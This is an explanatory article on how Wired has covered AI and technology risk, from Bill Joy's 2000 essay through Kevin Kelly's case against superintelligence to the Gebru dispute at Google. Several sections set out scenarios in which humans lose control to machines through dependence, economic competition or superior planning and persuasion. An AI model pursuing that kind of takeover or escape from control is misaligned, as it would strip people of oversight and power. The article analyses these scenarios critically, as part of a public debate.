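# Wired magazine and its coverage of AI risk since Bill Joy

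## Wired's early optimism and Bill Joy's warning

Wired is an American magazine about technology and its effects on business, culture and politics. Louis Rossetto and Jane Metcalfe led the group that founded it in San Francisco in 1993. Through the 1990s it was known for techno-optimism, the belief that new technology, developed with few restrictions, improves human life. In April 2000 it published *Why the future doesn't need us*, in which the computer scientist Bill Joy warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (manufacture at the scale of atoms and molecules) could drive humans extinct. Its contributors have argued about such dangers, particularly those of artificial intelligence, ever since.

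Wired's early optimism extended to the Extropians, a Californian movement that Ed Regis covered for the magazine in "Meet the Extropians" in October 1994. According to *The Politics of Transhumanism*, the movement wanted longer lives, greater human powers, expansion into space and a social order that emerges without central direction. McClellan (1995), in *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the London Observer, described libertarians who hoped to live for ever and to privatise the oceans and the air. *The Extropian Creed* lists several well-known names behind the movement, including the roboticist Hans Moravec, the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and Wired's own executive editor, Kevin Kelly. Much of Joy's later alarm came from books by Moravec, Drexler and Kurzweil.

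Wired's July 1997 cover story, "The Long Boom", offered readers "25 years of prosperity, freedom and a better environment for the whole world". The futurist Peter Schwartz wrote it with Peter Leyden, Wired's features editor (Dunn, 2022, *The end of the Long Boom*). They expected five waves of technology to drive the boom: personal computers, telecommunications, biotechnology, nanotechnology and alternative energy. Less than three years later, Joy's essay treated two of these, biotechnology and nanotechnology, as possible causes of extinction.

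Rossetto and Metcalfe lost control of Wired in 1998 to investors who sold it to Condé Nast, according to Nieman Lab, a site that covers the news business. CNNfn's *Conde Nast gets Wired* (1998) put Wired's circulation at 400,000 and reported that the editorial staff expected to stay in San Francisco. Katrina Heron had succeeded Rossetto as editor-in-chief in March 1998 and was still in the job when Joy's essay appeared.

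David Karpf, an academic who teaches a class on the history of the digital future, read Wired's entire back catalogue in 2018 and set out to reread it more slowly in 2023. He describes the Wired of the 1990s as a mix of futurism, libertarianism and techno-optimism, in which technologists, entrepreneurs and investors were the heroes and regulators and critics the villains. He cites Regis's admiring profile, in February 1997, of Julian Simon, a business professor who had won a bet with the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals would get cheaper during the 1980s. Karpf reports that economists later re-ran the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008 and found that Ehrlich's side would have won 63 percent of the time. He also complains that Regis never considered whether the air and water had improved because governments acted on the environmentalists' alarm. The same complaint applies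 to warnings of any kind, because a danger that shrinks after people respond to it doesn't prove that the warning was wrong.

"The Long Boom" carried a sidebar of ten things that might spoil its forecast, including an uncontrollable plague. Karpf points out in *The Curse of the Long Boom* that the article never considered how likely these were or how anyone might prevent them. He concludes that its optimism was a starting point rather than a conclusion drawn from the trends. Leyden has since answered that all ten happened in some form without stopping the larger story.

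Todd Lappin, an editor at Wired in its start-up years, thinks this kind of criticism overstates the hype. In a comment on one of Karpf's essays, he wrote that the magazine "wasn't optimistic per se" but was announcing that a technology would transform politics, the economy and culture, for the better in many ways and perhaps not in others. Karpf granted that he had missed the debates of the time, but replied that Rossetto, Kelly and the writer Stewart Brand had all defended optimism as both a useful strategy and objectively correct. Wired's early issues partly support Lappin. In its first year the magazine printed Mitch Kapor's fear that giant corporations would turn the new networks into electronic narcotics. But Kapor was worried about who would control the technology, and it is harder to find anyone in Karpf's selection from those years who asked whether some technologies should exist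 at all. According to the historian Fred Turner, quoted in the Tow Center's *Optimism or Boosterism?*, Kelly saw himself as a "convener of interesting ideas". An editor with that view of the job could publish an outsider who disagreed with him without making the outsider's essay the magazine's opinion.

The later debate uses terms that Joy mostly did not. AI risk is the possibility that AI causes grave harm, from misuse or accidents to human extinction. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. Joy used the word "robotics", which for him included intelligent machines, and grouped it with genetics and nanotechnology as "GNR".

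### From a hotel bar to the end of the species

Joy's career made it hard to dismiss him as an enemy of technology. He had developed the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems, where he was chief scientist, designed microprocessors, and worked on the Java programming language. He dated his unease to a conference in the autumn of 1998, when Kurzweil joined him and the Berkeley philosopher John Searle in the hotel bar. Kurzweil said that technology would improve at an accelerating rate and that people would become robots or merge with them. Searle objected that robots could not be conscious, though Joy's own argument does not depend on whether they can. Joy had always regarded such talk as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record as an inventor and took away a partial preprint of his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

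A passage quoted in that book troubled Joy most. It supposes that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people can, and it describes two possible outcomes. In the first, people accept more and more machine decisions because the results are better, until society is too complex for human minds to run and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". This happens gradually, without people handing over power in a single act or machines seizing it. In the second, a tiny elite keeps control, and the rest of the population, whose work is no longer needed, lives at its mercy. A ruthless elite might kill them, while a kind one would keep them fed, occupied and about as free as domestic animals.

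Readers of Kurzweil's book learn only on the next page that the passage was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people in a 17-year bombing campaign and gravely injured a friend of Joy's, the computer scientist David Gelernter. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and "criminally insane", but said he saw some merit in the reasoning of this passage. He read it as a case of unintended consequences in complex systems, like the overuse of antibiotics leading to resistant bacteria. Neither of the passage's two scenarios requires a malicious machine, and alignment in the modern sense would not remove the danger of the second, in which the machines do exactly what their owners want.

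Joy took a harsher mechanism from Moravec's book *Robot*. Moravec wrote that species almost never survive a meeting with superior competitors. Ten million years ago, a sunken isthmus of Panama separated North and South America. By his account, after the isthmus rose and joined them, northern placental mammals eliminated nearly all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. He argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would do the same to people by outbidding them for matter, energy and space until they could no longer afford the necessities of life. Moravec allowed that governments could slow this, perhaps for a long time, by taxing the robots' output and using the proceeds to support people. That possibility weakens his analogy, because the marsupials had no comparable protection. But it would protect people only while they kept enough political power to collect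 the taxes, and Kaczynski's first scenario is a reason to doubt that they would.

Joy took these passages to his friend Danny Hillis, who had co-founded the supercomputer company Thinking Machines. Hillis told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. This offers little comfort, because gradual habituation is how Kaczynski's imagined society loses control.

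### What sets the new technologies apart

Dependence and competition are dangers of intelligent machines, but Joy's argument about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) as a whole rests on self-replication. A bomb goes off once, but a robot, an engineered organism or a microscopic machine that can copy itself may become many. Joy had spent 25 years working on computer networks, where runaway copying can at worst disable machines or bring down a service. He expected it to do far more damage in the physical world.

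Joy also noted that nuclear weapons had required, at least for a time, rare materials and closely guarded information, and that biological and chemical weapons had tended to require large programmes. He argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) would require neither large facilities nor rare materials, so accidents and abuses would for the first time be "widely within the reach of individuals or small groups". He called this knowledge-enabled mass destruction. Governments had developed the older weapons in their own laboratories, but companies were developing GNR for profit, and he saw no profit for them in publicising the dangers.

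Joy's argument fits some of the three technologies better than others. It is clearest for genetics, where he had a specific fear that someone would release an engineered plague, whether by military design, by accident or in an act of terror. He had in mind Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a grieving molecular biologist does this alone. For nanotechnology he relied on Drexler, who had imagined "assemblers", molecular machines able to build almost any product cheaply, and also tough artificial bacteria that could outcompete real ones and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. Specialists called this the "gray goo" problem. Joy had stopped worrying about it when physicists persuaded him that nanotechnology might never work. He started again in the summer of 1999, when the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that circuits made of single molecules were now practical. Joy thought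 the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within 20 years. But a molecular circuit is a long way from a machine that copies itself in the wild, and Joy did little to explain how one would lead to the other.

Joy based his reasoning about intelligent machines on hardware. He had believed that the steady improvement of computer chips would reach physical limits around 2010, but molecular electronics now seemed likely to extend it for another 30 years. By 2030, people could build computers a million times as powerful as those of 2000. This figure follows from Moore's law at the rate then usually quoted, a doubling every 18 months, which gives 20 doublings in 30 years, or an increase of a little over a million times. Joy thought that much power would be enough for what Kurzweil and Moravec had in mind, and that from one intelligent robot it was "only a small step to a robot species" that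 makes improved copies of itself.

Joy did not explain how computing power would turn into intelligence. He said that in all his years of design he had never felt he was making an intelligent machine, because software was so fragile. He also took that fragility as a warning, arguing that people who struggle to make ordinary programs reliable will probably overestimate their ability to design a successor species safely. He feared that humans would lose control of intelligent machines or lose the competition with them, and that if people tried to escape both by copying their minds into machines, what survived would no longer be human. He did not describe any attack that a small group might carry out with intelligent machines.

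Joy cited two estimates of the danger. The philosopher John Leslie had put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", adding that people had always accused him of optimism. Joy noted that neither figure covers the many terrible outcomes short of extinction. Neither is an estimate for AI alone, and Joy gave no period for either, so they are more useful as evidence of what informed people were prepared to believe than as measurements of the risk.

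### Why Joy settled on relinquishment

Joy considered two other solutions before proposing his own. One, which some people had proposed, was to settle other planets quickly. If Kurzweil and Moravec were right about the timing, this might be necessary by the middle of the century, and Joy asked who would be responsible for the great majority left behind. He also doubted that the settlers would escape the problem, since they would take the same technologies with them.

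Others proposed defensive shields, which Joy compared to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan to stop Soviet missiles. He quoted the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who thought that local defences might one day let through only a few percent of missiles but that a national umbrella was nonsense. Letting through a few percent of a self-replicating weapon is worse, because whatever gets through can multiply. Drexler had suggested using nanotechnology to build an artificial immune system for the biosphere. Joy replied that such a system might attack the life it was meant to protect, as in an autoimmune disease. About shields against robots and engineered organisms, he said only that "similar difficulties" apply and that the side effects would be at least as dangerous as the threat. He didn't support this claim, but his conclusion depends heavily on it, because he reached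 that conclusion by ruling out the alternatives and never considered defences that are partial but useful.

Joy concluded that the only option left was relinquishment, by which he meant that people should hold back the most dangerous technologies by giving up some of the research that leads to them. He called open access to information a bedrock value of his society, but argued that even such a value needs re-examination if it puts everyone in danger of extinction. He did not say which lines of research should stop, but hoped people would work that out once they had agreed on what they wanted from the future.

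Joy thought the history of the atomic bomb showed the need to act quickly. Fear of a German bomb had started the Manhattan Project, but the work continued after Germany's defeat, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led it, argued against stopping. Joy thought it continued mostly because of momentum, since the first test was so near. In 1946 the United States proposed placing atomic weapons work under an international agency, but the plan failed at the United Nations, and within a decade both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs. He feared a similar race over genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, this time driven by commercial competition and without a war to excuse it.

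Joy acknowledged that relinquishment would have to be verified and that this would be difficult. Military and commercial uses of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) are hard to separate, which makes it hard to confirm that forbidden work has stopped. Inspectors would have to examine computer networks as well as buildings. Companies would resist to protect their trade secrets, and citizens to protect their privacy, so he proposed new legal protections for intellectual property in exchange for openness. Scientists and engineers would also have to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and report violations "even at high personal cost". Joy wrote that he himself would be obliged to stop making software more reliable if he came to believe that doing so made the world more dangerous.

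### The precedent of biological weapons

Joy's "shining example" of relinquishment was the American decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally and without preconditions, which the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 then formalized. As he told it, the United States saw that such weapons take enormous effort to invent but are easy to copy, and concluded that it would be safer if it did not develop them.

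Joy was right about the American programme. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), testimony to Congress by a historian of that programme, confirms that the United States announced the end of its offensive work in November 1969 and destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972. But Joy left out the Soviet programme, which the Soviet leadership approved for a massive expansion at the end of 1971, just before signing the convention. The expanded programme included 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. At least seven or eight plants could begin making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order, and by 1990 Soviet scientists had proof-tested 13 agents. The programme aimed to apply molecular genetics to germ warfare, so a signatory of the treaty Joy held up as a model was secretly pursuing one of the dangers he most wanted the world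 to renounce.

None of this was secret when he wrote. The Independent's *Russia broke germ weapons ban* reported that Russia's deputy foreign minister, Grigory Berdennikov, admitted in 1992 that activities banned by the convention had continued until March of that year. Leitenberg adds that Britain and the United States believed the programme was still running that September, and that nobody outside Russia knows whether or when it ended for good.

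Joy could fairly answer that the convention failed because it lacked the verification he was demanding. The original British draft provided for on-site inspection and a ban on research, but Soviet and American negotiators removed both. The treaty was therefore not a test of relinquishment as he meant it, with enforceable limits on knowledge. But the lack of a working inspection regime also weakens his claim that the convention had already done much of the groundwork, and his call for a regime "similar to that for biological weapons" on a larger scale.

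Joy's appeal to professional duty has a mixed record in this case. In October 1989 the director of a major Soviet weapons laboratory defected to Britain and told what he knew, making the kind of personal sacrifice Joy had in mind. But the convention had by then been in effect for 14 years, and Leitenberg names senior members of the Soviet Academy of Sciences among the small group that had kept the programme going. The programme continued even after it was exposed, although British and American leaders and officials pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991 to shut it down. Russia agreed in September 1992 to open its military sites, but it let the talks on access fail between 1993 and 1996, and three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

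Inspectors had more success when they offered funding. American and European programmes paid to convert the nominally civilian parts of the Soviet complex to peaceful work, which gave them access to those sites and some assurance that the research there was now legitimate. Verification of the kind Joy wanted might therefore have exposed the cheating years earlier, but other governments would still have had to persuade, pay or force the state responsible to stop. Joy named no body with the power to do that, and for GNR such a body would have had to deal with private companies all over the world as well as with states.

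## Arguments that Joy's fear was mistaken

Wired gave about ten pages of its July 2000 issue to replies to Joy. The editors introduced them in *Rants & Raves* by calling the debate "one of the most essential conversations of this new century". They wrote of the "grave perils" of GNR as though these were real, but they did not endorse relinquishment. A member of the Extropians' mailing list counted replies from 85 readers and, in the post *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), was disappointed that most were favourable. The member had expected readers of such an upbeat magazine to attack the essay fiercely, as the list had done. Even known enthusiasts such as the novelist Bruce Sterling and the publisher Tim O'Reilly praised Joy for speaking up. The editors had picked the letters, which they called a sampling, so the balance is a poor guide to what subscribers thought. Several admirers thanked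 Joy for raising the subject but did not say he was right about it.

The sceptical letters on AI criticised the weakest part of Joy's case, the step from computing power to intelligence. Davies (2000), a graduate student in robotics at the Georgia Institute of Technology, pointed out in *Letters to the Editor* that much advanced AI research didn't even tax the computers of the day. He thought the field was limited by "our understanding of intelligence at a process level". This was a fair criticism in 2000, but AI labs later built capable systems by training large neural networks with enormous amounts of computing, without first working out how intelligence operates. Better methods mattered too, but Joy's emphasis on hardware has held up better than Davies's letter would suggest.

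Other readers accepted some of the danger but disputed its nature. The journalist Gregg Easterbrook objected to Joy's picture of one species wiping out another, arguing that competition always brings a new dominant species back into balance. He allowed that human intellect, the factor most relevant to AI, might be an exception. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought the real threat came from biotechnology, and that biologists had shown how to handle it when they suspended some DNA research in 1975 and 1976. He complained that Joy's article was more likely to spread distrust than to build the trust such restraint needs.

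### The controls that Joy left out

John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, replied within weeks in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). They agreed that Joy saw the technological "juggernaut" clearly, but thought he had missed the social forces that steer and slow technology: governments, courts, protest movements, markets and professional networks. They also called Wired a cheerleader for the digital age and described its shift to warning as important and surprising.

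Brown and Duguid's main precedent in *Don't Count Society Out* (2001) was nuclear power. In 1940 the Caltech physicist R. M. Langer predicted that uranium would heat and light every home and that a reactor the size of a typewriter would drive a car. As late as 1974, experts expected some 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, but the country ended up with about 100. Brown and Duguid attributed the shortfall to cost, accidents, protest and regulation, none of which appeared in Langer's forecast. Genetically modified food was following a similar course. A company that had earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, a modified corn, faced costs of hundreds of millions after traces of it were found where they should not have been.

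In both cases, though, companies needed customers, permits or large, visible sites. Joy worried that a small group using GNR technologies might need none of these. A boycott that could ruin a seed company would put no pressure on someone who wanted to release a plague.

Brown and Duguid had a better answer to the fear of self-replication, which was that anything that copies itself depends on its surroundings. An invasive seaweed was spreading off France and California because it had found a friendly habitat without predators, and a virus that kills its hosts too efficiently destroys its own means of spreading. Artificial replicators would be far more delicate than seaweed, at least at first, and people could control the surroundings these replicators needed. Laboratories also watch one another, which helps to prevent releases and to trace them. The secret Soviet germ-weapons programme counts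 against that last claim, since its scientists kept quiet for years. But the point about habitats seriously weakens Joy's picture of machines that overrun the world as soon as someone builds the first one. It is less effective against fears about intelligent machines, which might change their surroundings to suit themselves.

In their reply to Joy, John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid dismissed the threat from robots. They wrote that robots could not learn in any significant way, and that computer science was almost as far as ever from matching the common sense and language of a five-year-old. Artificial life would remain a metaphor for society rather than a threat to it until it could do things like join a union or "survive a committee meeting". They cited a 2000 conference at MIT where specialists rated the possibility that robots would displace people on a scale from zero to five, and collectively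 answered zero. This part of their reply has aged worst. Software now converses fluently and writes working programs, so their only remaining argument is that machines have no institutions of their own, and a machine with access to human institutions may not need any.

Brown and Duguid also warned that exaggerating a danger does harm. Thomas Malthus calculated that by 2000 population would be 256 times larger and food production only nine times larger. Population grew only about sixfold, but his arithmetic helped to justify the harsh Poor Laws of nineteenth-century Britain. Yet Brown and Duguid believed that warnings like Malthus's had also helped to prevent the futures they described. On that view, Joy's alarm was itself one of the restraints he could not find, and they said that society should be grateful to him for it.

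### Whether relinquishment needs a police state

Virginia Postrel's "Joy, to the World", a June 2000 column in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, grants that cheap, self-replicating technologies "can be genuinely scary" but calls Joy's remedy "breathtakingly naive, blinkered, and totalitarian". She argued that if almost anyone could build weapons with these technologies, inspectors would have to watch every garage, basement and bathroom in a world of six billion people. China and India would develop nanotechnology for the wealth it promised, whatever Americans decided, and rich eccentrics would pay for biotechnology that might cure the people they loved. Joy had written that humanity would be safer if it could agree, as a species, on what it wanted. Postrel replied that it couldn't, and that a proposal that depended on such agreement was therefore not a policy.

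Postrel wanted resilience instead, meaning as much knowledge as possible and many ways to recover from a disaster. She noted that the United States had given up biological weapons but kept its Centers for Disease Control and went on vaccinating its soldiers. Joy had considered defensive shields and rejected them, partly because he expected their side effects to be at least as dangerous as the threat, though that objection is hard to apply to vaccination. But resilience assumes that enough people survive the first disaster to learn from it, and Joy was writing about extinction. Postrel also set aside "the killer robots" in a parenthesis, and never said what defense would work like a vaccine against machines more capable than their makers.

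Letters to Wired made the same objection. John Gilmore, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an online civil liberties group, expected a ban to push nanotechnology underground and leave everyone else unprepared when a secret laboratory succeeded. He thought a worldwide police state to stop it would work about as well as the war on drugs. George Gilder and Richard Vigilante likewise argued that relinquishment would mean policing science. Kurzweil, whose book had started Joy worrying, opposed giving up broad areas of technology but supported "fine-grained relinquishment" of particular dangerous things, to allow time to develop defences. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge liked the distinction and added that people should be suspicious of any relinquishment whose enforcers must keep the forbidden technology for themselves.

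These are strong arguments against a global ban, but they do not show that Joy's fear was mistaken, because Gilmore's secret laboratory is frightening only if the technology is as dangerous as Joy said.

### How Joy answered

Joy had replied to one part of this before Postrel's column appeared. In an April 2000 interview with Salon, he said that people had designed the American constitution and economic system, and could therefore choose what was in their interest, whether or not it maximised "someone's notion of profit or destiny". A member of the Extropians' list, who copied part of the interview into *Bill Joy interviewed in Salon* (T0Morrow, 2000), thought this showed that Joy misunderstood how order arises without a designer. Joy was right that societies make deliberate choices, but a constitution binds one country, and relinquishment would have to bind every country.

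Joy gave a fuller response in Wired when Reiss (2003), in *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, asked him whether the criticism had affected him. "Not really", he said, because he thought very little of it was well considered. He stood by everything he had written. He said he had left out solutions because they would have made the essay less striking, and had later published a short list of them in the Washington Post. He had also written two manuscripts for a book, but was not satisfied with the prescriptions in the second.

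Joy had moved a long way towards his critics on enforcement. In the essay he had called for verification on an unprecedented scale, but now he said that he did not want the government to do it, that centralised strategies failed, and that scientists had to "police themselves" with an oath and the help of international organisations. He also turned the police-state argument round, saying that a frightened public might accept the loss of its civil liberties if terrorists got hold of these technologies, so giving up some technological power could be the way to keep those liberties. But when Reiss asked what would make scientists accept limits, Joy answered "Catastrophe". He was more or less agreeing with Gregory Stock, who ran a programme on medicine and technology at UCLA. Three years earlier, in his July 2000 letter, Stock had asked whether Joy seriously imagined that people would forgo advanced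 technology without a disaster first.

Joy sounded even more resigned in a later interview with the journalist Steven Levy for Backchannel, a technology publication within Wired. In the passages Afflictor reproduces, he ranked genetic engineering as the most dangerous form of nanotechnology, because its products are compatible with human biology and can be contagious. He said AI clearly carried "ethical risks and danger", but he was watching it from a distance while he worked on clean energy. "I don't know how to slow the thing down", he said, so he had decided to build things people needed instead of trying to prevent what threatened them. He never withdrew his warning, but he had stopped believing that he himself could do much about the danger.

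### Kevin Kelly's case against superintelligence

By the time the debate in Wired turned mainly to AI, the sceptics included Barack Obama, who guest-edited the November 2016 issue while he was president. According to MIT News, he chose to discuss AI with Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab. In the remarks that Chorus.fm's *Barack Obama on AI, Medical Research, Self Driving Cars* quotes, he distinguished generalised AI, the kind in films that outsmarts people and decides it can do without them, from specialised AI, which uses algorithms for increasingly complex tasks. His science advisers had given him the impression that generalised AI was still "a reasonably long way away". He said specialised AI was already entering people's lives unnoticed. He thought generalised AI was worth discussing mostly because it raised questions about choice and free will that also applied to specialised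 AI.

Five months later, Kelly (2017) went further in *The AI Cargo Cult*, which challenged the belief that superintelligence was coming and might wipe people out. He attributes five assumptions to the believers and answers each with a "heresy". The title refers to Pacific islanders who, after the Second World War, prayed for the return of the aircraft that had brought them goods. The Technium, on Kelly's site, carries the full text as *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. Kelly had helped to found Wired and was still its editor at large, though the essay was his own opinion. In July 2000 he had responded to Joy by proposing reports that would forecast the effects of each new technology and then check the forecasts years later.

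| What the believers assume | Kelly's counterclaim |
|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than people, at an exponential rate | Intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless |
| People will give AI a general-purpose intelligence like their own | People do not have general-purpose minds, and AI will not have them either |
| People can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will limit the imitation of human thinking in other materials |
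| Intelligence can expand without limit | The dimensions of intelligence are not infinite |
| An exploding superintelligence can solve most human problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

Kelly argued that intelligence has many dimensions. He blamed the first assumption on charts that place a small animal, an ordinary person and a genius along one line, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom does in *Superintelligence*. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, he argued, and a squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of acorns better than any human could. He expected AI systems to exceed people in many respects, but wrote that "no one entity will do all we do better".

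Tests of current models support much of this. The research group Epoch AI gave six of them tasks from its own work, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2 on these tasks, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's general index of ability. The ranking can also change from one field to another. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that this earlier Astra led the Fable model of the time in mathematics, with a record index score, but trailed it by three points in software engineering.

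But "meaningless" is too strong. The same few models are near the top in both fields, which is why a single index is useful to users. A machine also would not have to be better than people at everything to be dangerous. Being better at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers might be enough.

Kelly also wrote that, although the money and computing going into AI were growing exponentially, he could find no evidence that its performance was. He asked Kurzweil, who replied that each new level of ability took exponentially more effort, so the levels arrived one at a time. Kurzweil still expected machines to match people by 2029. Progress since then has at times been very quick. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat a difficult strategy game to winning over 90 percent of runs at its basic setting. But a win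 rate can't keep doubling, and there is no agreed unit for measuring a doubling of intelligence, so results like this don't answer Kelly's objection.

**No general-purpose minds.** As of late 2026, this claim has held up worst. Kelly thought that evolution had fitted human intelligence to one way of life and that all minds, like all machines, face trade-offs, so a system that did everything would do none of it as well as a specialist. A reply to him, *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, argued that the trade-offs that constrain evolved brains need not limit artificial ones. A data centre, for example, doesn't have to fit inside a skull or run on food.

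AI has since proved famous open conjectures in mathematics, and general-purpose models have done much of this work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and has helped to solve long-open problems. OpenAI says it also fills in forms, drafts research summaries, analyses scientific data and tests software. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, describes giving one model a deliberately odd mixture of jobs. The model worked out how to turn a small USB keyboard into a games console and wrote six games for it. It also planned a business after reading the public agendas of 201 local governments, and rebuilt a famously difficult literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941.

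Mollick concluded that this was "almost" AGI, which he defined as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks that they can do on a computer. The first version of the Auden course was accurate but joyless, and the model offered confident readings of poems without considering what Auden had said about them. It identified neither fault until Mollick complained. This is one user's judgment, but graders in Epoch's stricter tests found similar weaknesses in models doing research, which reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. Kelly's picture of a tool that does many things imperfectly is therefore still partly right, but he was wrong to expect that breadth would keep a system from excelling at anything.

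Kelly's third counterclaim concerns the Church-Turing hypothesis, which holds that all sufficiently powerful computers can do the same computations. He pointed out that this assumes unlimited memory and time. Very different real machines won't run the same process at the same speed, so he expected human-like thinking to need something like human tissue rather than silicon. He argued that as the tissue got closer to a real brain, it would become cheaper to make a human, which takes nine months.

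The recent results are not evidence for or against this claim, because the models that produced them do not copy brains. The claim also offers little reassurance, since a machine can be dangerous, or prove a theorem, without thinking as people do. Kelly himself expected silicon minds to be alien and thought this was their main advantage.

**Finite intelligence.** Kelly wrote that temperature, space and speed all have limits, so reason presumably does too. He asked what evidence there was that "the limit is not us". He imagined many new kinds of mind rather than an intelligence explosion, and listed more than twenty, from a very slow one built on vast memory to one that could design a greater mind but not understand itself.

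Kelly's general claim that intelligence has limits still stands, since no experiment could show that intelligence is infinite. His suggestion that humans might already be at the maximum now looks weak, at least in mathematics, where AI has settled questions that generations of specialists could not answer. Most of what people feared from superintelligence could happen even if the limit were only some way above the best humans. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* found Kelly's arguments unconvincing. It held that machine intelligence would almost certainly surpass human intelligence eventually, but denied that any sudden leap was imminent.

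Kelly's last and best argument is that progress needs more than intelligence. He called the opposite belief, that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress, "thinkism". He argued that even the most powerful mind could not cure ageing by reading every existing paper, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Cells take days or years to respond to an experiment, and physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still need a particle collider. Simulations help, but they run faster than reality only by leaving something out. He applied the same reasoning to AI that designs better AI, which would also need experiments, data and trial and error.

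The mathematical results don't weaken the argument that the physical world holds AI back, since a proof requires no laboratory. The gap between test scores and practical effects gives the argument some support. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) observe in *We tried to automate Epoch* that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than the list of benchmarks on which it beats people. They blame this partly on the benchmarks, which favour tasks that are easy to grade, so the gap is not clean evidence that the physical world is the obstacle. The argument is weakest for AI research itself, which is where believers in rapid AI progress most need it to fail. AI experiments run on computers, and more and faster machines can shorten many of them in a way that nobody can shorten the life of a cell.

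Despite his title, Kelly ended by conceding that he might be wrong. He wrote that the chance of a superhuman AI was "greater than zero", so he agreed with OpenAI that engineers should work on making AI friendly and giving it human values. He compared the danger to an asteroid strike, which justifies some spending on defence but shouldn't govern how people plan cities or explore space. That comparison depends on the probability being very small. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids by counting them and tracking their orbits, but Kelly's low estimate for AI rested on his five counterclaims. The one about general-purpose minds did the most to make superintelligence look remote, and it has since weakened the most.

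## The view that present harms and corporate power matter more

A third view, which Wired has aired prominently since 2021, is that the pressing danger comes from existing AI systems and the companies that own them, rather than from the future machines Joy and Kelly disagreed about. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, wrote on Facebook after a large AI conference in 2016, "I'm not worried about machines taking over the world". She was worried about groupthink, insularity and arrogance among the people building AI. She had met six other Black people among the conference's 8,500 attendees.

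The post appears in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021), a Wired cover story by one of the magazine's senior editors. Simonite traces Gebru's concern to her research. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at MIT, tested commercial services that guessed a person's gender from a photograph of their face. The services were nearly perfect for white men and highly inaccurate for Black women, probably because their training photographs showed too many men and too many white people. One of the services belonged to Microsoft, where Gebru then worked. A product manager questioned her about the study, and her laboratory promoted the press coverage.

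Google hired her later that year to co-lead its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. The team had some success in changing products. Gmail's suggested replies defaulted to "he" when a message mentioned an engineer, and Google removed the gendered pronouns after a team member raised the problem. The team also helped persuade Google to restrict its face-recognition service to public figures and offer it only to vetted media customers, although Microsoft and Amazon were selling theirs for almost any use.

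### The paper that Google rejected

The dispute that ended Gebru's time at Google was about large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict likely sequences of words. Google's BERT had learned from 3.3 billion words and OpenAI's GPT-3 from almost half a trillion, most of it copied from the web. In September 2020 Gebru and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, began the paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". A stochastic parrot is a statistical mimic that repeats language without knowing what it implies.

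The paper drew on earlier studies, not new experiments, to raise two main concerns: the energy that training consumes and the contents of the training text. Web text includes racism, sexism and extremist propaganda, and models trained on it pick up these patterns. The datasets are too large for anyone to clean or even describe, so engineers can't know what a model has absorbed. Columbia Journalism Review quotes the paper's conclusion that relying on "datasets too large to document is inherently risky".

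In November 2020 Megan Kacholia, a Google executive, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, was allowed to read her a list of the paper's supposed faults but not to send it. By her account, the list contained claims that the paper treated its topics "casually", that it was too bleak, and that Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid the problems described. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* prints an email that Gebru sent to an internal mailing list for women and one that Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, sent to staff after she had gone.

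| Point in dispute | Google's version | Gebru's version |
|---|---|---|
| Review | The paper arrived a day before its deadline, when the rules required two weeks, and went to the conference before reviewers had responded | More than 30 researchers had received it for comment, and the policy and press staff had known of it for two months |
| Content | It ignored newer work on making models more efficient and less biased | Nobody would say who objected, or discuss what she could change |
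| Departure | She set conditions for staying, and Google accepted her resignation | Google fired her |

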